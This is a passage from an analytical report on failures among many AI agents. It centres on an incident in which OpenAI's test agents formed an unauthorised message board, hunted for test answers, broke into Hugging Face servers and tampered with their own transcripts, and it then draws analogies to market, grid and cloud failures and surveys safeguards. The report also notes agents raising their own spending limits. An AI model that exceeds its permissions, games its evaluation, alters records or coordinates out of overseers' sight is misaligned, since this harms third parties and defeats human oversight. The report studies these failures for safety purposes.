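The models of shared resources predict that self-interested agents will benefit from others' cooperation without contributing themselves. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding. Agents posted their discoveries even when these didn't help with their own task, and some took part in experiments that could end their run.

The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. In one experiment, an agent agreed to try something that might crash its environment and promised to report back. It never did, and after ten minutes other agents posted warnings not to repeat the test. Another agent still had a very large budget and doubted that it should give it up, but eventually agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

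That calculation depended on the false belief about scoring. An agent that considered itself poisoned thought it had little to lose, and recruiters used this as an argument, but it could actually have passed at any time. The sacrifices may therefore overstate how far these agents would go for one another when they have something at stake. One agent that saw a real risk to its own score and little benefit to the group cancelled its experiment minutes before it submitted.

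OpenAI suspects that the models' willingness to cooperate came from training. It teaches them to divide work among several agents using an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to settings where they had no such tool. In Hammond and colleagues' classification, the result was collusion, and more cooperative agents would have made it worse.

### The attack

When an agent showed on 11 July that it could extract data from a Hugging Face server, other agents left their projects to join the attack. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, and by the afternoon roughly 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack. Coordinators assigned agents to separate lines of work. Over three days, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

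Fortune (2026) reported early on that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They also found the two goals hard to tell apart, so the finding that more agents focused on the scorer is more reliable than the percentages.

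Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part. Agents on the board could also restrain one another, at least on smaller matters. When one asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied.

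These internal controls were unreliable. In one case, an agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reported problems to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

### Gaps in the evidence

The case covers one company's agents in one evaluation. OpenAI agreed on seven questions with the outside investigators and set the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

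The investigators eventually obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. An earlier set of about 285 had covered only around 30%, by OpenAI's estimate, and the investigators revised their account substantially when they received the rest. Agents had also tampered with parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. All the tampering the investigators found was small and obvious, but they can't rule out that they missed something subtler.

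The three investigators had six days at OpenAI, far too little time to read the transcripts, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make the behaviour look more innocent or the teamwork more impressive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

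The basic sequence rests on time-stamped messages and is probably sound. The counts of motives and attitudes deserve less trust.

No one ran a controlled comparison either. Researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks without the board to measure its contribution, and keep the board but remove the impossible tasks to measure their effect. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things no agent could have managed alone, which is clearly true of experiments that end the run of the agent conducting them. But they also write that it's difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

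### How much the case says about ordinary deployment

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and misleading messages from other agents. It adds that its customers' agents run with protections that the test lacked. In a follow-up experiment, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its commercial products. A separate system that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked.

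A hundredfold reduction applied directly to the 700 attackers would leave seven, and seven agents might never have formed a group. However, OpenAI tested its own product, describes the experiments as preliminary and says only that the tendency "can" fall this much. A bank that builds agents on the same model may write its own instructions and software, and would then have no reason to expect the same reduction.

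OpenAI also states that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved that system with examples from the incident, so it has the benefit of hindsight. An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself. On 27 June, staff received an alert and found the message board, but they let the run continue.

The events of May are the best reason to doubt that the problem is limited to cyber tests. The first note came from an agent that needed a protein database it couldn't reach. A few days earlier, another agent had tried to get around its restrictions because a spreadsheet task referred to blocked files. Missing files and broken links are common in office work, and so are shared services where an agent can leave a note. However, these events happened in training runs without the commercial protections.

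OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had shown a general tendency to set up unauthorised boards since at least May. The investigators add that other companies' agents have reportedly done the same, but it was outside their remit to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI stresses that the circumstances were unusual, but it calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models to have similar abilities soon.

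The two positions are compatible if one separates how the failure worked from how often it will happen. The case shows that agents can use a shared service as memory, adopt aims from it and act on them against a third party. It does not provide a usable failure rate for deployed agents, because OpenAI did not choose the tasks or safeguards to resemble normal use. Also, only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the test joined the board. The servers they attacked were in live use, but none of the agents was managing a bank's money or running a power grid.

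### How incidents become public

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, and the two detailed reports followed on 26 August, more than three months after the first note. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests.

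Outsiders know this much because OpenAI chose to share over a thousand transcripts with the investigators and let them return twice. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but say that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgement calls. An arrangement that depends on the investigated company's consent is a weak basis for learning about failures the company would rather not discuss.

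Investigating an incident with many agents also requires more records than investigating one with a single agent. The investigators could trace how an aim spread only once they had both the messages and the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. The messages alone would have shown that an agent posted an order, but often not whether other agents followed it or why.

Researchers can search public posts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, for instructions aimed at other agents, but counting these posts measures only attempts. An attempt succeeds only if another agent reads the post and acts on it. The evidence for that is in the second agent's records, which usually belong to its operator. The operator may not have kept them or may never learn that the post existed.

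## Failures of earlier automation in markets, power and cloud services

Companies that run AI agents usually own the records of what those agents did, but some failures of older automation have detailed public accounts. In a market crash in 2010, a sudden loss of electricity demand in 2024 and a cloud outage in 2025, independent automated parts depended on something they shared, and stored information affected what they did next. None of the programs was a language-model agent, so these cases are analogies. They can show how systems with this structure fail, but not how often AI agents would fail in them.

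### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. Staff of the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

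A mutual-fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts to sell. |
| 2:32–2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts while prices fall rapidly. |
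| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level that morning. The exchange pauses E-mini trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise. |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities take place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier level. |

A volume target normally keeps a large sale from overwhelming the market, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also includes trades between intermediaries, many of them fast programs that buy and resell within the day. Together, the intermediaries in Kirilenko and colleagues' data never held more than 6,000 contracts net. They couldn't absorb the sale, so they had to resell contracts, sometimes to one another, and every resale added to the volume that the selling program tracked.

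The program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute. If it met its target of 9% of total volume, that volume was about 30,000 contracts a minute. Suppose a third of this was intermediaries trading with each other. The program would then have sold 900 more contracts a minute than 9% of the remaining volume.

The shared resource was the pool of waiting buy orders, which each sale used up and new buyers replenished. The stored information included the previous minute's trading volume and stop-loss orders, which investors leave with a broker to sell automatically if the price falls below a limit. Like an old note in an agent's memory, such an order can take effect in a situation its writer never imagined. On 6 May, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders in individual shares and funds when few buyers were left, which pushed those prices down further.

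Most of the trading programs worked normally during the 2010 flash crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders' buying and selling followed prices in the same way as on the three previous days. This pattern could still do harm, because these traders tended to buy within seconds when prices rose and sell within seconds when prices fell. Slower market makers did change their behaviour.

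Researchers disagree about the role of the large sale. Nanex, a market-data company, argues that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately with waiting buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this kind.

The five-second pause came from software that stops trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price beyond a set limit, which was 6 index points for the E-mini. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, so in the earlier stock equation, withdrawals stopped while regrowth continued. An auction then set a new starting price.

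The pause probably helped, but it came when buyers were scarcest, and low prices might have attracted new ones anyway. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits in all share markets. It was praising its own mechanism, but the crash supports its case for wider coverage. The pause didn't protect other markets, where some shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

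### Data centres that counted to three

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Nearby data centres then stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid, more than most nuclear reactors produce. In its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces most of the loss to a simple counter.

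When a line fails, automatic switches disconnect it and then try to reconnect it, because many faults clear within moments. This fault was permanent, so each attempt made the voltage dip again, to between 25% and 40% of normal.

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | Device fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | First attempt, both ends of the line |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | Second attempt, end A |
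| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | Second attempt, end B |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | Third attempt, end A |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | Third attempt, end B |

Batteries can power a data centre through a dip this short, and it then normally returns to grid power. But some data centres count dips, and if they detect a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, they switch to backup power until a person reconnects them. In a later presentation, NERC (2025) called this logic "3 strikes you're out". About 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours, although the first three dips lasted only 166 milliseconds in total.

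The line's protection cleared every fault properly and the data centres protected their equipment as their owners intended, but the two sets of rules caused trouble in combination. If the second and third rounds of attempts had each come 45 seconds later, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, though by a margin of less than half a second. This assumes that every site used exactly the typical setting. Such a delay would also mean a longer wait whenever the second attempt was going to succeed.

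The shared resource was the grid's limited capacity to absorb a sudden change. Too many sites left the grid at once, the reverse of the El Farol game, in which too many agents turn up. Generation exceeded demand, which raised the grid's frequency, and lightly loaded lines raised the voltage. Operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for an equally sudden loss of demand. The stored information was each site's count of recent dips. Because the sites had similar settings, their switch to backup power was a common-cause event.

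The grid coped easily this time. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, against a normal 60 Hz, and settled in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment that was raising it. A commentary in the trade magazine POWER points out that a data centre's own event log wouldn't show any of these effects as a problem, so each owner could conclude that its protection had worked perfectly.

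### A larger repeat

NERC recommended that grid companies require computer models of how large customers respond to faults, study how much demand a fault could remove, and account for this when setting their reconnection attempts. The losses continued, and another 1,500 MW or so of demand disconnected in the same area in February 2025. NERC issued a formal alert in September 2025, according to the timeline in Lauby (2026), in *NERC Large Load Actions*, but about 3,800 MW disconnected on 22 July 2026.

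*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. A line failed, and its automatic attempts to reconnect repeated the fault. Data centres dropped 2,970 MW of load, which raised the voltage. Just over a minute later, other data centres reacted by dropping another 1,099 MW. The two figures add up to slightly more than the estimated total, so all three are approximate.

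The second wave looks like contagion, since the first group of data centres disturbed the others by affecting the voltage, without exchanging messages. But the last two reconnection attempts came only 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, so new voltage dips may also have contributed. The joint review was still under way when PJM and Dominion presented these findings.

A PJM official said the data centres were disconnecting too early, according to PJM's account of the event. PJM had seen the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances, and had agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Data centres weren't subject to NERC's standards. Six days before the July 2026 event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding rules by the end of the year. Those rules won't specify how severe a dip data centres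 must withstand, and PJM doesn't expect those requirements until 2027.

PJM didn't wait for them and proposed its own connection requirements for large computing sites in September (PJM, 2026). Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to the federal regulator in November.

### Who acts in the control room

People made the main decisions in the July 2026 event. PJM's control centre ordered generators to cut output to match the lower demand, and operators brought the voltage back down with some help from automatic protection. Neither Wharton nor PJM describes an AI agent giving or approving an instruction. AI tools may still have advised the operators, and two accounts of one event can't show how other control rooms work.

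No single organisation controlled both the power stations and the data centres. The grid operators could direct the power stations, but the data centres' own systems controlled when they disconnected from the grid. Their owners decided when to reconnect, and did so within 30 minutes. In Reid and colleagues' terms, this is federated governance with rules that didn't yet cover such behaviour.

NERC's draft definition of a computing site, which Wharton reproduces, includes buildings that train or run AI. Owners and operators of computing sites that use at least 50 MW and connect at 100 kV or more would have to register. AI therefore appears in these rules as a source of electricity demand. An AI agent could affect the grid without access to any control room. For example, an agent that moves computing jobs between data centres to save money also moves their electricity use, and copies of it might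 all move jobs at the same time.

### An outdated plan at Amazon

The cloud outage began when the result of a correct check became outdated. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, and many of its services depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which turns a service's name into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans for these directory entries. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans independently, so that if one failed, the others could continue.

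On the night of 19 October 2025, the following happened:

1. An Enactor started to apply a plan after checking that it was newer than the one in force.
2. Unusual delays held it up. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every entry.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It didn't repeat its check.
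4. The second Enactor deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied, including the old plan that was now in force.
5. This emptied the directory entry. It also left the system's records inconsistent, so no Enactor could apply another plan, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

Each of the main steps was sensible. Independent copies protect against a breakdown, retries deal with delays, and clean-up removes clutter. The plans and directory entries were more like shared memory than a limited resource, because nobody could use them up.

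The DynamoDB outage left AWS short of physical servers that could host new virtual machines. To host them, a server needs a lease that a management program regularly renews. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 am Pacific time, so many servers needed new leases that attempts timed out before they could finish, and the program queued more attempts, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

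Waiting wouldn't have helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a manager can handle 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 5,000 in time. If the queue holds 50,000, the other 45,000 expire before the manager reaches them, and their replacements recreate the overload.

Engineers limited new requests and restarted the managers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am, every server had a lease. Erasing stored information solved this part of the problem because the backlog was causing it. At OpenAI, by contrast, agents soon replaced the message board that staff had erased.

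Another backlog then delayed the network settings for new virtual machines. Automatic health checks tested some machines before their settings arrived, marked them as faulty and took working capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off automatic removal.

The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and some customers' databases took until the next day to recover. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but callers to companies using AWS's call-centre service got busy tones or silence. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

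AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans before turning them back on. It also planned to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, slow incoming work when queues grow, and test the recovery of its server managers. This account comes from AWS itself, but it is specific enough for outside engineers to check the logic.

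### What carries over to language-model agents

Protective rules caused much of the damage in all three cases. Stop-loss orders limit an investor's losses, voltage-dip counters protect computers, and health checks keep traffic away from broken equipment. Automatic risk rules also caused most of the market-wide selling in Kohli's simulated market. Operators of AI agents could therefore look for instructions such as "if anything seems wrong, withdraw the money" and ask what would happen if every agent followed them at once.

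AI agents may be even more prone than older programs to acting on outdated information, because they can spend minutes reasoning between looking something up and using it. Suppose two payment agents each see $100 in an account and each prepare a payment of $80. Both read the balance correctly, but the account can't cover both payments.

Unlike fixed rules, language models can interpret context. A dip counter can't distinguish six dips caused by one broken line from six separate threats. An agent could read that the grid operator had isolated the line, and perhaps keep the data centre connected. But each dip lasted less than 70 milliseconds, so fixed equipment would still have to control the immediate response. An agent would have had far more time to help with the AWS repair, which took hours. Agents may also understand a warning and still fail to hold back, as those that drained the shared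 energy reserve did.

An agent can also leave a written explanation, whereas researchers had to infer the trading programs' behaviour from trade records. Such explanations are useful but not fully reliable. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, some models named the correct goal while their fund still held the stocks they had bought for the old one.

Fixed rules are much easier to analyse than language models. Anyone who knows that a counter triggers at three dips in a minute can calculate how a different reconnection schedule would affect it. A language model has no comparable setting, and its response can change with the wording of a message, the agent's history or chance. An operator can run tests to estimate how often an agent disconnects, but can't test every situation it might meet.

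Even fixed programs are hard to test exhaustively when several run at once. Two programs with ten steps each can interleave those steps in 184,756 orders, and three such programs in about 5.6 trillion. The AWS fault appeared only when steps ran in an unusual order. Language-model agents are harder still to test because what each step will be is also uncertain.

Faults in AI agents would also be harder to repair. AWS could correct a specific fault in its code, but developers usually can't find and remove one faulty rule inside a language model. AWS also controlled every copy of the faulty programs and could switch them all off. The dip counters belonged to many companies, and two years after NERC's first case, no binding rule required any of them to change a setting. AI agents that belong to different banks or data centres would likewise have no single owner who could switch them all off,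 even if they all ran on the same model.

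## Safeguards and the evidence for them

No single switch can turn off agents that belong to different owners, so it is important to have safeguards that act before a shutdown is needed. Some limit what agents can take from a shared resource. Others control what agents remember, change what they gain from overuse, or keep a failure from spreading. In the table, "borrowed" marks a safeguard that other fields use but whose effect on AI agents is uncertain.

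| Acts on | Safeguard | Who has to apply it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Quotas | Whoever controls the resource | Borrowed; some simulations |
| | Congestion charges, reserved capacity | Whoever controls the resource | Borrowed |
| | Random timing | Each agent's operator | Borrowed; simulations of spread-out trades |
| Memory | Recorded origin, expiry dates, write permissions, rollback | Whoever runs the memory | Borrowed from databases and security |
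| | Instructions kept apart from notes | Each agent's operator | Indirect, from drift experiments |
| Incentives | Binding commitments | An enforcer that all sides accept | Simulations |
| | Liability | Lawmakers and courts | Borrowed |
| | Scores that don't reward overuse | Developers and principals | Proposed |
| The system | Varied models and settings | Each operator, for its own agents | Simulations, with mixed results |
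| | Joint tests | All operators, or a regulator | Central banks are experimenting |
| | Circuit breakers | The exchange or platform | Used in markets; simulations |
| | Human approval | Each operator | Common in finance, but hard to scale |

### Limits on shared resources

A quota caps what each agent can take. In the earlier example of a reserve that holds up to 100 units, regrowth peaks at 10 units per round when the reserve is half full. A quota of 2.5 units for each of four agents would hold it at 50, but with no margin. If an accident lowers the level to 45, regrowth falls to 9.9 while the agents still take 10, and the reserve runs short in the 48th round. With a total quota of 9 units, the reserve would recover from any level above about 34.

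A quota that rises and falls with the reserve is safer than a fixed one. If the agents may take 20% of the reserve, they get 10 units when it holds 50 but only 8 when it holds 40. At 40, the reserve regrows by 9.6 units, so it recovers. The drawback is that a smaller share may be too little for an agent to operate, since a pump that needs three units can't run on two. The operator also needs an accurate meter to track the reserve's level.

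Borah's experiment supports limiting powerful agents, because groups survived more often when the dominant agent was capped. But agents must not be able to change the cap. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without a person's approval. This doesn't show how often they would do so in normal use. Still, the bank or wallet provider should enforce spending limits in software that the agent can't edit.

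A cap also applies equally to urgent and wasteful use. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that operating systems can limit what a program consumes but don't connect its consumption to the value of its goal. Foster argues that resource budgets should be a basic part of building agents. The proposal is conceptual and doesn't specify who would judge a goal's value.

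Congestion charges let users decide for themselves when to request a resource. In the earlier game, three agents share a resource with room for one. Self-interested agents request it half the time, which overloads it in 50% of rounds. Suppose each agent that requests during an overload is charged 0.6 of a win. If the other two agents each request a third of the time, a request earns an average of 4/9 − 0.6 × 5/9 = 1/9, the same as holding back. The agents therefore settle at requesting a third of the time, and overloads fall to 26% of rounds.

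Electricity suppliers and cloud companies already charge more at busy times. But this approach relies on agents weighing the charge correctly. The agents in the energy experiment drained their reserve even though this forced them to buy expensive power. Charges also favour principals with money over those with urgent needs.

Reserving capacity protects urgent needs directly. A grid operator could keep a tenth of a line's capacity for hospitals and water pumps, but that share would sit idle most days. Lending out the idle capacity would put some of it to use, provided the operator can take it back faster than an emergency develops.

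Random start times make overloads less likely without needing a central operator. Suppose 100 vehicle fleets each charge for one hour during an eight-hour night. If they all start when the cheap rate begins, the power line has to supply all 100 at once. If each picks one of the eight hours at random, an average of 12.5 fleets charge per hour, and a line that can supply 25 at once is overloaded on fewer than one night in 500. Some fleets have to wait, and those that must leave early can't take part.

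The random number should come from ordinary software rather than the language model, because copies of one model may all pick the same hour when asked to choose at random. The larger models Mori and Johnson tested overloaded a shared resource more often than agents deciding by coin flip would have.

### Memory that people can correct

Ding and colleagues suggest six questions about any stored item: what gives it authority over an action, who may use it and when, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether someone can reverse its effects, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a command. The note with the instruction to "ask for 20% more" computing time included none of this information.

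A record of the entry's origin would have shown that one agent wrote it during a fault. Such a record takes little storage, but it has to stay attached whenever the entry is summarized or copied. It also has to be accurate, which nobody could assume on the message board in the Hugging Face case.

An expiry date would have removed the note after the repair. However, a security agent's warning about a compromised supplier could expire too, with worse consequences. Operators can reduce this risk by having the system recheck old notes instead of deleting them automatically.

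Write permissions would have kept the note in one agent's private memory until a reviewer approved it for the others. But they also slow the spread of useful lessons and give reviewers more to read. The permissions must cover every place where agents can write, since OpenAI's agents left text in a service meant for installing software.

Rollback restores memory to an earlier state. It works best soon after a mistake, before other agents have copied the error. Suppose a cash-management agent reads a false balance on Monday, uses it in a forecast on Tuesday and makes a payment on Wednesday. Restoring Sunday's memory removes the false balance and the forecast, but it doesn't reverse the payment or delete a copy of the forecast saved by a purchasing agent. Ding and colleagues therefore want payments and other outside commitments to remain traceable to the records that authorised them.

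They describe rollback as the rarest capability for managing stored information over its lifecycle, and warn that it gives attackers a new target. An attacker who can trigger a rollback might, for example, restore a permission that the operator had withdrawn. Deleting a record may only stop searches from finding it, and the same information can survive in a summary.

An operator may be unable to check any of this before choosing a memory product. Ding and colleagues designed a test protocol that scores how a system changes and repairs its stored information, as well as whether it answers correctly. Their pilot illustrates which governance details current memory software doesn't expose.

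Keeping a principal's instructions separate from agents' notes addresses goal drift. The operator stores the goal where agents can't edit it, reloads it each session and marks everything else as information rather than instructions. This would have preserved the treasurer's thirty-day cash floor when the agent condensed its notes.

However, an agent that can see the right goal can still follow its history instead, as some models did in Menon and colleagues' tests. Separation protects only the text of the goal, so operators also need to check the agent's actions against it. Strict separation can also delay legitimate changes to the goal, because only the principal can make them.

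Deleting suspicious notes may stop an error from spreading, but it can also destroy the only evidence of how the error began. Operators can usually preserve that evidence by moving the notes to an archive that investigators can read but agents can't. They may still lose some of it if the notes contain personal data that the law requires them to erase. The archive also needs protection because it holds the system's most harmful instructions in one place.

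### Making restraint pay

Memory controls do little when overuse is profitable and the agent remembers its goal perfectly. Binding commitments can help by making restraint safe, as they did for many of the banks in Fu and colleagues' simulation. A real bank would need a contract, a payment system or a regulator to enforce these commitments, and savers would lose access to their money in an emergency.

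Liability makes the user who causes damage pay for it. Suppose ten companies share a resource, and one can gain 3 by overusing it while causing damage of 10, spread equally among all ten. Without liability, that company bears only 1 of the damage, so overuse is profitable. If it has to compensate the other nine, it bears all 10 and overuse is no longer profitable. But if the victims can prove who did it only one time in five, the company's expected cost is 1 + 9/5 = 2.8, and overuse is profitable again.

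Liability will often be difficult to prove when the damage comes from many small actions. In a bank run, for example, no single withdrawal causes the run, and each saver has a right to the money. Liability rules are unsettled even for ordinary payments. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) lists liability for erroneous or fraudulent agent transactions among the biggest questions for regulation and industry standards.

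Scores act earlier than liability because they shape what an agent tries to do. If an extra hour of computing time gains an agent 1 point but makes the other agents lose 2 points in total, the agent has a reason to take the hour when it is scored individually but not when the team is scored together. However, team scores make it hard to see which agent did useful work.

Tests could also give credit for a well-supported answer that a task has no solution. In OpenAI's July incident, agents that had been given impossible tasks could pass only by cheating. Agents might then declare hard tasks impossible to get the credit, but testers can catch this by including tasks that only look impossible. Nobody has rerun OpenAI's test with this change to see whether it would have prevented the attack.

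Breeden also raises the possibility of building public policy objectives into trading agents' goals. A firm that did this alone might earn less than its rivals in normal times and share the benefit of a calmer market with them. This is a tragedy of the commons, so a rule for all firms would probably be necessary.

### Variety and joint tests

Using several AI suppliers protects a firm when one supplier fails. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank drew this lesson in November 2026 from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. A firm also needs to know that it can switch suppliers, but the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that only a minority of UK financial firms had tested their plans for leaving one. The three largest suppliers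 accounted for 79% of reported supplier relationships for cloud and computing services, and 54% for AI models accessed through an interface.

Variety among agents can also make coordination worse, as it did for the agents with different driving conventions in Hammond and colleagues' experiment. For example, one supplier's agent could interpret "urgent" as within a minute and another's as by the end of the day. Operators can limit this problem by agreeing on common formats and conventions while still using different models.

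The kind of variety needed depends on the failure. In Kohli's simulated market, varied risk rules helped but varied opinions about shares didn't. A firm that buys three different models but gives them the same rule for leaving the market could therefore gain very little protection.

Joint tests can reveal such a common rule before a crisis. The tester puts different firms' agents into the same simulated market, applies a shock and measures how many sell at once. According to Breeden, the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub are experimenting with simulations of this kind to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. The Bank of England also has experience with multi-round stress simulations, in which firms respond as they learn what the others have done.

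Firms may be reluctant to hand over agents that contain their trading strategies. A regulator could reduce this problem by running the test itself and giving each firm only its own results. The test would still miss agents that belong to savers or unregulated companies. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

### Pauses and human approval

A circuit breaker stops or slows activity after it crosses a set limit. The pause in the 2010 flash crash probably helped, as did the trading cap in Kohli's simulation. Exchanges already have the authority to pause their own markets. But if people know a pause is coming, they have a reason to leave the market before it starts.

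The ten-depositor bank from the earlier example shows both effects. It holds enough cash for three withdrawals. If it pauses further withdrawals after the third, it never has to sell assets cheaply. Each remaining depositor later receives 1.10 instead of 1, so those who can wait have no reason to run, whatever the others do.

A depositor who needs to pay wages on Friday may value a delayed 1.10 less than 1 today, so they want to be among the first three to withdraw. With the pause in place, their assistant might withdraw at the first sign of trouble instead of waiting for better evidence. A bank can reduce this rush by exempting small essential payments, though some money would then continue to leave.

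Stock markets face the same problem as prices approach a limit. China's exchanges introduced market-wide pauses in January 2016, and the rule ended trading early on two of its first four days before officials suspended it. Share prices were already falling, so the episode doesn't prove that the pauses caused the selling, but it shows why testers should measure behaviour before a limit is reached as well as after.

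Agents work more slowly when a person must approve each action. If twenty agents each ask for approval ten times an hour and each request takes a minute to review, the 200 requests would occupy more than three reviewers full time. If one action in twenty is irreversible, reviewing only the irreversible ones would take ten minutes an hour.

Deciding which steps are irreversible takes care. A fund can buy back shares its agent sold, but perhaps only at a much higher price. An agent may split a large transfer into many small ones that each look harmless, so any limit on transfers should apply to the total over a period.

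Approval also can't prevent harm that arises only from many actions combined. If a thousand customers each approve a withdrawal from a weak bank, every approval may be sensible and the bank can still fail. Requiring approval would at least slow the run, because people have to read and respond to a message. However, the run on Silicon Valley Bank was very fast even without AI agents.

Human approval is currently the norm in UK finance. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents in the 2026 survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any broad autonomy. Even counting future plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and don't represent the whole sector.

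This restraint may not last as the number of agents grows. Breeden thinks that relying on a person to approve every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the board's draft advice on oversight. An AI monitor can read every request, but it may share the blind spots of the agents it checks. Hammond and colleagues warn that it may also collude with them.

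### Controls that one organisation can't apply alone

Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance, which determine who can apply these controls. A company that runs every agent can on its own set quotas, restrict memory, change scores and require approval. On a shared marketplace, it needs common rules for many of these controls. In an open environment, it may depend on public infrastructure that does not yet exist, such as standard ways to establish an agent's identity.

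If savers' assistants caused a run on a bank, it would cross all three tiers. The bank can check who controls an agent, limit how fast it moves money and hold more cash. The company that makes an assistant can stagger its transfers. Neither can set limits for other companies' assistants or see how many of them would react to the same warning.

If only one bank delays transfers that agents request, some of its savers may move their money to a faster competitor beforehand. A rule for all banks would remove that disadvantage, but the assistants may fall outside financial regulation. Legal 500 reports that tools that give general information rather than individual recommendations are currently unregulated in the UK.

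In the framework, a company whose agent operates in an open environment has two broad choices. It can restrict what the agent is allowed to do there, or it can let a general-purpose agent take part under rules that several overlapping bodies maintain. The company can impose restrictions immediately, but they make the agent somewhat less useful and protect only that company.

Reid and colleagues identify risks that no existing organisation is in a position to address. They describe these gaps for policymakers but don't recommend specific laws. They also caution that some oversight methods depend on properties of today's models that may not last. One failure they cover is communication between agents drifting until people can't read it, which would make message logs much less useful.

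### When agents learn their way around a restriction

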